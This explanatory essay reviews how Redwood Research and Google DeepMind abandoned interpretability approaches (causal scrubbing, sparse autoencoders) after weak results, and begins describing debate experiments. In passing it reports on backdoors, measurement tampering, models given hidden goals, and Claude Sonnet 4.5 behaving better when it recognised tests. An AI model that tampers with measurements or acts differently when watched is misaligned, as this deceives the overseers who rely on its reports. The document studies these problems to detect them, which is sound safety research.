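In late 2021, about half a year before the announcement, Redwood decided that the classifier project had gone well enough to split its research between continued adversarial training and interpretability. Shlegeris now thinks that verdict was "a little premature". The postmortem did not mention this decision, which a harsher look at the evidence might have changed.

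Redwood chose interpretability partly because Anthropic's researchers had shared unpublished work on the subject and Paul Christiano thought it a reasonable direction. Shlegeris also believed it suited him because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts. He said he regretted this part of the decision most, since another skill turned out to matter more.

Redwood took up mechanistic interpretability, which involves taking a network apart into small components and working upwards to an account of how the whole computes its answers. If this worked extremely well, developers could read a model's plans directly and refuse to deploy one that was plotting against them. Greenblatt joined around December 2021 and first worked on the theory of adversarial training, without working with any models. He said this work was reasonable but went nowhere. He then moved to interpretability too.

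In its best-known result from this period, Redwood traced how a small language model works out which person in a sentence is receiving something. Shlegeris's contribution was to tell the lead researcher to find the biggest circuit ever (a circuit is a group of components that together carry out a task). He thought the paper helped the field, partly by showing that things would not always work out as neatly as people wanted.

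### Putting a number on an explanation

Redwood then used a method called causal scrubbing to try to find out how good such explanations were. An explanation is a claim about which parts of a network matter and which features of the text each part responds to. Suppose a researcher claims that one component only registers whether a passage is in French. The tester replaces the component's activity on one French passage with its activity on another, chosen at random. For parts that supposedly don't matter, the replacement can come from any passage. If the explanation is complete, the model should predict the next word about as well as before.

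The result is a score. Let L be the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. The share of performance that the explanation accounts for is

(L_broken − L_swapped) / (L_broken − L_intact),

where L_broken is the loss when the tester destroys all the information in the part under study. If the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 4.0 for the broken one and 3.85 after the swaps, the explanation scores 15%.

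Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled that in late 2022 Redwood applied this method to a variety of explanations that people had proposed over the years. The scores were unimpressive, and Shlegeris said that this shook them, because they had thought that some of these explanations were good. The podcast contains no figures, but an earlier source does. In December 2023, ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, debated the field's prospects in writing. (The first name is Greenblatt's username, and Shlegeris and Habryka also took part.)

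One of the sceptics' examples was the induction head, a component that researchers had found in many language models. It is supposed to continue repeated patterns, so if "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a text, the head predicts "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* estimated that replacing such a head with a simple program that followed this rule would recover only 10% to 20% of its contribution to the model's performance, and cited Redwood's causal scrubbing results in support. By that estimate, most of what the head did was either something else or a more complicated version of the rule.

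Nanda saw these heads as evidence that models contain real structure rather than an incomprehensible mess, but he did not claim that they only did induction. His best example of a thorough explanation was of a different head, in a small model. His students could account for 77% of its effect, or 30% to 40% with a more specific explanation. The sceptics did not consider this a complete explanation.

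The two sides disagreed about how high an explanation's score had to be. The sceptics pointed out that even a small, old language model closes most of the performance gap between a broken model and GPT-4, at least at predicting ordinary text. By their rough calculation, which they said needed checking, an explanation that captured less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe something no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. An explanation that captured 90% might leave out everything that made GPT-4 more dangerous. Nanda called this a compelling point but doubted that 99% was the right target. He thought the differences that mattered for safety were probably concentrated in a few places where GPT-4 got things right and GPT-3.5 did not, so a partial explanation could still capture them.

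Nanda argued that the test itself might cause part of a low score, because swapping activity between passages can put a network into a state it never normally reaches. The sceptics saw no reason to blame the test when the explanation could simply be wrong. The participants also discussed retraining the rest of the network around the proposed explanation, which might separate the two possibilities but has its own difficulties.

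Redwood's scores are reasonable evidence that particular explanations were less complete than people had thought, but much weaker evidence that nobody can find better ones.

### "Is" or "was"

Greenblatt had meanwhile tried to produce a better explanation. He studied how very small language models, with two to four layers, predict whether "is" or "was" is more likely to come next. Researchers usually pick a behaviour that looks easy to explain, but Greenblatt chose this one because it mattered a good deal to the models' overall performance and many different influences would feed into it.

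He rewrote the model as a sum. The first-order terms describe how each earlier word independently affects the prediction. The second-order terms correct for pairs of words, the third-order terms for groups of three, and so on. He then read huge amounts of web text to work out what each group of terms was doing, and looked for terms he could simplify or set to zero.

Greenblatt found many small rules. A capital letter would change how strongly the model attended to a word, one term would partly cancel another, and later layers made further adjustments that he could not easily describe. He said there was no clear way to write it all down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model. He made more progress with models specially built to make the sum mathematically easier to work with. The higher-order terms took a lot of computation, and he spent a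 lot of effort on code to handle them.

Most of this work remains unpublished. Based on it, Greenblatt warned that interpretability researchers may show that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour and then report it as the explanation, without checking how much of the behaviour it accounts for. Many smaller mechanisms may together matter more.

The project did not settle whether people can ever understand language models in this way. Greenblatt doubted that his sum was the right level to study, thought he had spent too long on infrastructure, and cautioned that results from tiny models might not carry over fully to large ones. Shlegeris gave a more general reason for pessimism. Biologists can think in terms of proteins because the atoms in a protein are attached to one another and interact far more with each other than with anything else. He suspected that neural networks have no equivalent,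 and that any summary of what they do above the level of the raw mathematics will therefore lose a lot of information.

### December 2022

In December 2022, Redwood was running REMIX, a programme that brought in 30 to 50 junior people, by the critics' count, to do mechanistic interpretability. During a week's break that month, Shlegeris asked himself whether the whole approach made sense. He remembered becoming steadily more sceptical.

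Greenblatt dated the change earlier, saying that Redwood's leaders were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began, partly because they had not got very far and partly because the best work elsewhere did not seem very advanced. If he is right, Redwood invited dozens of people to work on an agenda that its leaders had begun to doubt. The critics had asked in 2023 whether the programme could be justified, given that Redwood planned to leave the field within six months, and they thought that many of its projects had lacked proper mentoring. But a training programme can be useful even if its organisers move on. A member of ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, replied to the critics that Redwood's bootcamps and other community-building had been ARC Evals' biggest single source of recruits.

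Redwood's leaders also went through the possible uses of interpretability one by one, looking for problems that nobody could solve without examining or changing a model's internals. Greenblatt recalled that they found an easier approach to nearly every specific problem. Even where internals did seem useful, the sensible first project rarely required an explanation that a person could understand.

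Shlegeris and Greenblatt gave two different accounts of what Redwood should have done. Shlegeris first said they should have behaved like biologists with the first microscope, looking at many simple things and reporting whatever was interesting. Greenblatt later suggested that not doing interpretability at all would have been reasonable. Shlegeris agreed, and thought they should have spent the time working out what an AI company would need to manage its risks. A new group deciding whether to enter the field would want to know which account to believe, but Greenblatt said he had no strong view. He thought they made many of the mistakes because they weren't very good researchers at the time and had poor instincts about when to give up and how to produce a simple first version.

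### When the simple methods won

In the first half of 2023, Redwood looked for problems where methods that use a model's internals would do better than methods that use only its behaviour. One was detecting backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in its input. The team began with elaborate detection methods, some based on ideas from causal scrubbing. Simple baselines did better, and Greenblatt said the team was slow to discover this. Problems in the existing literature also made the work harder.

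Another project produced a benchmark for measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes measurements falsely indicate success, for example by interfering with a sensor. Greenblatt had expected this to be easy, but finding suitable test settings took a long time, partly because the available models were so weak. Here too, the simplest methods worked best, and better than the team had expected. He still believes in the research direction but doubts that the paper will prove very valuable unless someone follows it up. A third idea, training models to be consistent across related answers, never led to an experiment that excited the team.

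These results led Redwood's leaders to insist on good baselines and on trying the simplest thing first. Greenblatt said the whole field needs to start with a very good benchmark, because without one it is hard to show that a complicated method beats a simple one. He also noted that in recent exercises where researchers try to find a hidden flaw in a model, it had been enough to spot individual active features, without any detailed explanation of how the model worked.

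Shlegeris thought that Redwood had gone too far in looking for problems that behavioural methods could not solve. In his view, it had invented strange, abstract settings to guarantee that those methods would fail, when it could have studied ordinary settings where methods using model internals plausibly had an advantage.

### The literature and the people who stayed

Greenblatt said that he and others at Redwood had felt "gaslit somewhat by the literature". Papers had given them the impression that researchers understood models better, and had tested their hypotheses more rigorously, than was true. Some of the papers had specific flaws, while others had none but still gave too favourable an impression. He acknowledged that Redwood might have read them carelessly.

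This complaint is hard to assess because Shlegeris and Greenblatt did not name the papers. The estimate for induction heads gives it some support. But Nanda pointed out in 2023 that one of the original papers showed only that induction was one of the things a head's weights did, and did not claim it was the only thing. In that case at least, part of the exaggeration may have come from readers.

They also complained of shifting goals. Greenblatt recalled an early ambition, which he associated with Chris Olah of Anthropic, to translate entire models into code that people could understand. He thought that the field had moved to more modest aims without saying so, and worried that Anthropic was relying on interpretability more than the field's progress justified. Shlegeris said that Redwood tended to remember the original goal and be annoyed at having missed it.

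Shlegeris was fairly generous to the researchers who carried on with interpretability. He said Nanda wants to write papers in which something good happens, and called this a constructive attitude that he had no real objection to. Greenblatt agreed that picking out good projects and getting students to do them was productive. Shlegeris now thinks interpretability research is worth doing, though not for the reasons that first attracted Redwood. This is close to the position of the sceptics in 2023, who called mechanistic interpretability a reasonable bet for some resources.

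### How long the public waited

Outsiders reported Redwood's departure from interpretability before its leaders explained it in any detail. The critics wrote in March 2023 that Redwood was moving away from the subject. In another critique from that year, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, the author guessed that Redwood was leaving because anything one might do with interpretability is probably easier to do without it, and cited a 2023 conference talk on Redwood's plans. Greenblatt's later recollection suggests the guess was largely right.

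By December 2023, a year after Shlegeris's week in the empty classroom, the main technical arguments were public in ryan_greenblatt and colleagues' debate about what the field can achieve. A podcast in January 2026, about three years after the event, gave the history of the decision, including the unpublished experiments and the doubts around REMIX. Some of that delay was trivial, since Shlegeris took five months to edit the recording. For comparison, the classifier team published its postmortem four months after its announcement.

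Redwood had already posted its causal scrubbing work on the Alignment Forum by early 2023. The story of "is" and "was" and the leaders' reasons for leaving the field would also have helped anyone choosing a research topic then, but they came three years later.

### The three accounts compared

| | Team's postmortem, September 2022 | Anonymous critics, March 2023 | Shlegeris and Greenblatt, January 2026 |
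|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Classifier | All of Redwood | Classifier, interpretability and later projects |
| Evidence for the shortfall | Attack times and test results | Published output, set against that of other groups | Memory, with few figures |
| Cost | None | Total grants, size of team, departures | Number of people on the classifier |
| Reasons for changing course | Faster learning in simpler settings | Inferred from outside | Poor scores, easier alternatives, their own inexperience |
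| Pressures on the authors | None | Ties to the main funder | Competition with Anthropic for recruits |

The critics reported the funding that Redwood had left out, but they could only add up its grants, which came to $14 million. That money paid for the classifier, interpretability, training programmes and unpublished projects. Nobody has released a breakdown, so readers still cannot compare what Redwood spent on interpretability with what it learned from that work.

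The leaders' account supports some of the critics' inferences. Redwood expanded too early, much of its research went unpublished, and its researchers were inexperienced in ways that mattered. The account gives less support to the claim that the classifier project was doomed from the start. In their history of this period, Shlegeris and Greenblatt did not discuss the layoffs or the ties to Open Philanthropy, the most uncomfortable subjects for Redwood as an employer and grant recipient. They were much more open about their own scientific mistakes. By 2026 they had moved on to other research that they considered more successful, so these mistakes were probably easier to admit than they would have been in 2023.

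The leaders' memories are also easier to trust on the classifier than on interpretability. Shlegeris said he could not recall every detail, but his summary, that the techniques had made the classifier somewhat, but not hugely, more robust, agrees with the paper and the postmortem. The interpretability work has no postmortem from the time to check their memories against, and the two men differ on whether the doubts came before or during REMIX. Greenblatt's experiments are still mostly unpublished, so a group that wanted to know whether his method failed because of the idea or the infrastructure would have to rebuild much of it.

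## A change of priorities backed by experiments: Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

About three years after Redwood left interpretability, its leaders explained why, mostly from memory. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team made a similar move in March 2025, but published its experiments at the same time. In the team's update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the team's main subject for much of 2024, had done worse than a far simpler method at a practical task, so the team would give SAE research lower priority.

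### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). The activations encode what the model has computed so far, but a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list. Each concept corresponds to a pattern across the whole list, called a direction, and these patterns overlap. The overlap causes little interference if only a few concepts are present at once.

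An SAE is an attempt to undo the overlap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard version. An encoder first turns the activations x into a much longer list z:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc and b_enc are numbers learned in training, and f is a function that leaves most entries of z at zero and none below it. Each entry is a latent. A decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up one learned direction d for each latent, in proportion to how active that latent is:

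x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second grows with the total activity of the latents, which favours solutions that use few of them. λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer designs cap the number of active latents instead. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a small Google model with 2,304 activations per layer, and between 80 and 320 of the latents were active at a time.

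Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn. They label each latent afterwards by looking at the passages that activate it most. Early SAEs produced latents that seemed to represent things like DNA sequences and legal terminology.

Many teams found this method exciting because it needs no labelled data, so it might turn up concepts that nobody had thought to look for. The most ambitious hope was to list all of a model's concepts and search the list for dangerous ones. After the first successes on small models in 2023, researchers applied the method to much larger ones, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. In a 2024 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic research on them as its two main goals.

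Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers could not check an SAE's latents against one. They mostly scored each SAE on how accurately it reconstructed the model's activations with a given number of active latents, and it was unclear how much a better score reflected a better understanding of the model.

### A test of the programme

Smith and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on knowing the true concepts. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with something as ambitious as catching a deceptive model, they should already make it possible to do something new. They looked for a task that people outside interpretability cared about, had an objective score, and seemed to suit SAEs. They would compare the SAE with a well-made baseline. Ideally the SAE would beat the baseline, but they would also have been encouraged by one that came close while working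 in a different way.

The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt, even when the prompt contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to trick a chatbot into complying. The baseline was a dense linear probe, which multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the prompt is probably harmful. They compared it with sparse probes, which worked the same way but used only one or a few SAE latents.

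The team expected the dense probe to do at least as well on familiar data, because it learns from labelled examples of what it has to detect. SAEs seemed more promising on unfamiliar data, because a dense probe has so many weights that it can easily pick up accidental regularities in its training examples. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger, violence and profanity. If the SAE had a latent for each of these, a probe restricted to a few latents would have to rely on the relevant concepts.

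### Harmful prompts and unseen jailbreaks

For training, the team took harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of instructions. It added four jailbreaks to harmful requests, including one that asks the model to play a character in a coming-of-age show. It also created harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request. A harmful prompt kept its label even if the jailbreak worked.

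This produced 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. Another 3,850 examples, taken from other sources, were out of distribution, meaning that they differed in kind from the training data. They included two jailbreaks absent from the training set and new ways of making a harmful text innocuous, such as asking for synonyms of its key words. Where jailbreaks varied in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training set to make the final test harder.

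The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters. The team scored each probe by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a perfect probe would score 1.

The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. A probe on a single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training set. With about 20 latents, a sparse probe fitted the training data and handled new examples of the same kind almost perfectly, but it did worse than the dense probe out of distribution, where the team had predicted it would do better.

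It is hard to tell how much worse the sparse probes did than the dense probe out of distribution. Smith and colleagues call the sparse probes' results "distinctly worse" in their summary, but write in the detailed results that using five or more latents left only a small gap. They list exact scores for the dense probe but only plot those for the sparse probes.

The dense probe's near-perfect score also limited what the experiment could show. No SAE could have done meaningfully better, so the task could not show an ability that simpler methods lacked. The experiment was still informative, because a tie was a real possibility and the team had said in advance that it would be content with one.

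### Checking the execution

After disappointing first results, the team suspected a problem with its SAEs. It had trained them on the chat model's activations, but only from ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's replies. SAEs trained this way might have missed concepts that matter mainly in conversation.

So the team trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, and the best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE sometimes came close to the dense probe. Overall, though, fine-tuning closed only about half the gap. Neither resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning nor adding the probes' training prompts to the data made a clear difference.

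To help locate the problem, the team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals. If the SAE had preserved everything relevant to harmful intent, the probe would have done just as well. It nearly did on familiar data, but out of distribution its score fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with a fine-tuned one, to roughly 0.95 and 0.96. The SAEs had therefore lost some of the relevant information before anyone chose which latents to use.

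These checks support a narrow negative result, that sparse probes on these SAEs, at this layer, did not generalise better than a dense probe. The team was less sure why. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of concepts. The SAE might have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or its latents might represent accidental regularities just as well as real concepts, in which case sparsity would not bias a probe towards the concepts. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these were true. Better training might fix poorly learned or missing concepts, but if harmful intent doesn't break down into a few concepts, even a perfect SAE would not have helped.

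### The question-mark latent

SAEs did help find faults in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts appeared to respond to question marks. The team checked the prompts and found that every harmful one was an instruction, while the harmless set included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The two sets also differed in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before the final comparison.

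The clean-up slightly biased the comparison against SAEs, because the dense probe also benefited from it. Without it, the probe might have learned to look for question marks and then failed on unfamiliar prompts. The team doubted that it would have noticed the fault using dense probes alone, unless someone had read through the data by hand. But it also knew that researchers had used simpler methods to find similar faults.

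### The decision

Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Other researchers had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at making a model forget dangerous knowledge, at steering its behaviour and at detecting deception. The method also had known faults, such as feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate in cases where a more specific latent activates instead. The few successes against proper baselines involved narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text).

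The team argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them. It decided to pause basic research on SAEs, keep them as one tool among several, and work on other subjects, including models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. It speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in SAEs, but encouraged people with a promising way to fix a known fault in SAEs to pursue it. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the update, later said that team members disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved.

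The update collected short reports that the team did not think would make a good paper, and some of the work was unfinished. One report was about latents that are active on more than about a tenth of all tokens and often seem to mean nothing. A common training penalty depends only on the average frequency across all latents, so a few can be active constantly as long as the rest are rarely active. The team added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, which removed most of the overactive ones. When a reader questioned the idea, a team member replied that they would have checked it more thoroughly if they had been continuing with SAEs, but thought it was better to release it than not. The team did not say how much staff time or computing its work on SAEs had required.

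### The study that turned negative

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported the parallel finding closest to the team's own experiment. It compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 datasets, with tasks that included spotting front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows logically from another.

Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, who led the study, had begun with a two-week project under Nanda and posted a hopeful account of it. On about 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time, and 35% with fewer than 34 training examples. The probes also seemed more robust when some training labels were wrong. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a researcher's tools.

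Kantamneni and colleagues used a stricter comparison for the full study. Someone who tries many SAEs and keeps the one that does best on the test data will find some that win by luck. In the early project, Kantamneni and Engels had chosen their preferred SAE by its test results, though they had given the baselines the same advantage. The full study instead imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods, who picks one for each dataset using validation data and only then sees its test score. They compared these test scores with and without SAE probes in the quiver.

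With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes also did not meaningfully improve the average score when training data was scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other. In the test with wrong labels, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary probe, because the labels would have distorted the practitioner's choice. The SAE probe again lacked the advantage it had seemed to have in the early project.

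Ordinary probes also generalised better on eight sets of altered data. The researchers traced one of the SAE's failures to a latent that detected the phrase "living room". It scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after they translated the prompts into French. The latent did not respond to the French phrase at all, which a person reading its label would have had no reason to expect.

How often the SAE probes won depended heavily on the baseline. When both kinds of probe used only the last token of a prompt, the SAE probe won on 2.2% of the datasets. When the researchers let it use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, it won on 19.6%, but the ordinary probe was still limited to the last token. Against a baseline that could also use the whole prompt, it won on 8.7%. The researchers suspected that a weak baseline might also explain why researchers at Anthropic had reported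 a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset.

Even the data-cleaning results were less special than they had looked. One latent had led the researchers to ungrammatical sentences that a well-known grammar dataset labeled as correct, but an ordinary probe could find such errors too. SAEs were still more convenient, because public websites already offered searchable descriptions of their latents.

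Kantamneni and Engels later wrote that they had really wanted SAEs to win, but that promising results kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong baseline. They added a note to the top of their hopeful post saying that the results were now substantially more negative. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published the study in 2025, so some negative results do get through peer review, though this one used 113 datasets.

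### How weak evidence adds up

The DeepMind team changed course because of several results, none of which it found decisive. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks SAEs have a 50% chance of becoming an important tool. Suppose also that a test like DeepMind's fails 90% of the time if SAEs won't become important, and still fails 54% of the time if they will, because any one task may be a poor fit. Each failure then multiplies the odds that SAEs will become important by 0.54/0.90, or 0.6.

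| Independent failures | Odds that SAEs will be important | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.13 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 7% |

Five failures come close to settling a question that one leaves open, but multiplying their probabilities is only valid if the tests are independent. Suppose all five tests use the same SAEs, and that even if SAEs will be important, there is a 30% chance that these ones are bad enough to fail every test. If they are good enough, each test fails 34% of the time, so the overall chance that any one test fails is still about 54%. The probability of five failures in a row is now 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.34⁵, or about 0.30, if SAEs will be important, and 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, if they will not. The person's belief that SAEs will be important falls only to 34%, hardly lower than after a single failure.

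The real tests were far from independent. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both probing studies, which mainly used layer 20 of versions of the same model. Both also relied mainly on SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection that DeepMind's team had released. Arthur Conmy, another author of the update, also worked on the study about making models forget. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments on a model from Meta with another group's SAEs. They also compared eight SAE designs on a smaller model and found no statistically significant improvement from the older to the newer ones. These checks make it less likely that one bad set of SAEs explains all the results.

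The shortage of successes is also evidence, because many researchers had been looking for good uses of SAEs and had a strong incentive to publish any they found.

### Did the experiment test SAEs?

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, doubted that sparse probing tested the main claims for SAEs. In an exchange with Nanda on X, he argued that even if an SAE divided a model's activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe that used a few of those concepts might not generalise better than a dense one. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers improve when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. If they don't, he thought, that counts against the usefulness of interpretability in general, and he had seen no strong reason to expect an advantage here. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about Kantamneni and Engels's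 study, likewise suspected that an ideal SAE could lose such a comparison and still be extremely valuable for understanding how a model works.

Smith and colleagues had partly conceded the point, writing that in hindsight they were much less sure that even the best possible SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Nanda still thought that if people justify SAEs by their practical usefulness, SAEs should help with tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with a slightly worse score, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAE had not found the right concepts.

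A reader of the update offered a different interpretation, that the model might have its own notion of harm, which overlaps with the benchmark's labels but isn't identical to them. An SAE that captured the model's notion accurately would predict the labels less well than a probe trained on them, but would be more useful for understanding how the model works. The reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. This seems a fairer test of whether an SAE describes the model, though it would not show whether a developer should use one as a filter.

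Other objections concerned what SAEs are for. Tom McGrath, who also took part in the exchange on X, said he was excited about methods that learn without labels because they are the only way to learn something new. A linear probe can find only what someone has already thought to label. Nanda agreed that most of the attractive uses of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses. He leaned towards thinking that these uses could justify giving SAEs a central place in the field, though he saw good arguments either way.

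Marks put only about 35% of interpretability's expected value in finding unanticipated problems. He was more interested in cases where researchers know about an unwanted influence but have no data that isolates it. He had worked on one such case, a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. Researchers could find the SAE latents that responded to gender and switch them off, without collecting examples that separated gender from profession. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks said this made him less confident that the SAE method would succeed on harder cases, although he still thought the idea behind it was sound.

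### Later admissions

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025, was more self-critical than the March update. The update had mostly assessed the method, while this statement also assessed how the team had managed its research. The team said it had made "significant tactical errors" in its SAE research because it had measured progress by how well SAEs reconstructed activations rather than by what anyone could do with them. Its designs had reduced the reconstruction error, but nobody knew what a smaller error implied or how small it had to be. The team felt it had learned little about its main question in the first six months after Anthropic's influential 2023 SAE paper.

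By then the team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks as its main goal. Robert Wiblin, who had interviewed Nanda for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarised Nanda as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead". The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and looks for a measurable task that stands in for it. It tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only if those fail. Redwood's leaders had reached a similar conclusion after simple baselines beat their own methods. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to limit this to about two weeks, after which they look for a task that can check their findings.

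This policy has a drawback. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton's and Darwin's theories. The team's experience with SAEs supports its case for regular feedback, since it could not tell from a year of better reconstruction scores whether to continue. But this approach depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and the dispute with Marks shows how easily experts can disagree about what a task measures.

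### Comparisons with random baselines

In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested the usual measures of SAE quality, beginning with artificial activations for which they knew the right answers. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and mixed about 20 of them to make each example. They trained four types of SAE on these examples, with the correct number of latents and level of activity.

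In the simplest version, all the directions were equally common. Three of the four SAE types reproduced about two-thirds of the variation in the data but found almost none of the directions; one of them found three out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents for each example, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. TopK found 43%, and the other three types found 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions, though TopK's success shows that this depends on the SAE's design.

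The researchers then used real language models to compare ordinary SAEs with versions whose training was heavily restricted. In one, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values while the rest was trained. In another, the encoder was random and fixed. In the least restrictive version, which they called "soft-frozen", the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value (1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular).

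The soft-frozen SAEs came close to ordinary ones, reproducing 79% of the variation instead of 85%. In a test of whether a language model could predict from a latent's description when the latent would be active, they scored 0.88, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They also matched or beat ordinary SAEs at changing one fact in a model's output without disturbing others.

Calling these SAEs a "baseline" makes them sound more random than they were, because they still had plenty of room to learn. Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a cosine similarity close to zero, but a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with an unrelated target. The completely fixed versions are a cleaner comparison. They did clearly worse at reconstruction, scoring 0.58 and 0.60, and at editing facts.

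On the single-latent probing test, however, even an SAE with a fixed random decoder could match an ordinary SAE. Both versions of one design scored 0.70. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, so a good score with a single latent is weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's own concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of the method. They trained their own SAEs, and their paper shares no authors with the DeepMind update, so their results are more independent of it than Kantamneni and Engels's study was. The results further support the team's complaint about reconstruction scores but provide little evidence about whether SAEs are useful for discovery.

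### The teams that continued

Work on SAEs continued elsewhere. Korznikov and several of his co-authors had themselves proposed a new type of SAE in 2025. The Matryoshka design had impressed Smith and colleagues because it seemed to reduce feature absorption. But it was one of several designs that showed no significant gain in Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison, and one of the three that recovered few of the directions in the artificial data.

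The best results have come from open-ended investigation. In its later statement, Google DeepMind's team credited SAEs with helping to show that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that they sometimes plan ahead. It also cited an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and SAEs helped others who did not know the goal to find it. But Marks, who worked on the exercise, said that searching the model's training data by meaning was also a good baseline. He thought this showed that the task was easier without interpretability than he and his colleagues had realised.

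When Anthropic's interpretability researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, its rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had dropped to zero, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. The researchers found a direction in the activations associated with recognising tests and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind's account, SAEs offered no improvement over this simple technique, and the best direction came from comparing activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used the case to argue for trying simple methods first.

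## Write-ups that name the obstacle: debate, factored cognition and heuristic arguments

Redwood and Google DeepMind each ended up with several possible explanations for their disappointing results. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who tested a method called debate at OpenAI, blamed one specific weakness in the method. Their *Debate update*, posted in December 2020, describes a kind of dishonest argument that their rules could not defeat and how to construct more examples of it, so other researchers could work on the problem without repeating the experiments.

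*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI agents take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. If lies are easier to expose than to defend, agents trained to win should learn to be honest.

The judge needs little expertise because the debaters keep narrowing the dispute. In an example from Barnes, Christiano and colleagues' *Writeup*, an earlier report on the experiments, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater says eight. The dishonest debater then claims that five of the nine are no greater than 10. The honest debater says four, so the next round is only about the numbers up to 10. A round later, they disagree about whether there are one or two primes between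 5 and 10, which the judge can check without counting the rest.

Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with little computing power could get correct answers to any question in the class PSPACE if the debaters played perfectly. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical number of steps. But the proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

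### People in place of machines

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and others at OpenAI tested debate on people. Two debaters who understood a problem argued for different answers, one of which was wrong, in front of a judge who did not understand it. The team reasoned that if no set of rules could make human experts helpful to a layperson, it would also be hard to use debate to train an AI system with superhuman expertise.

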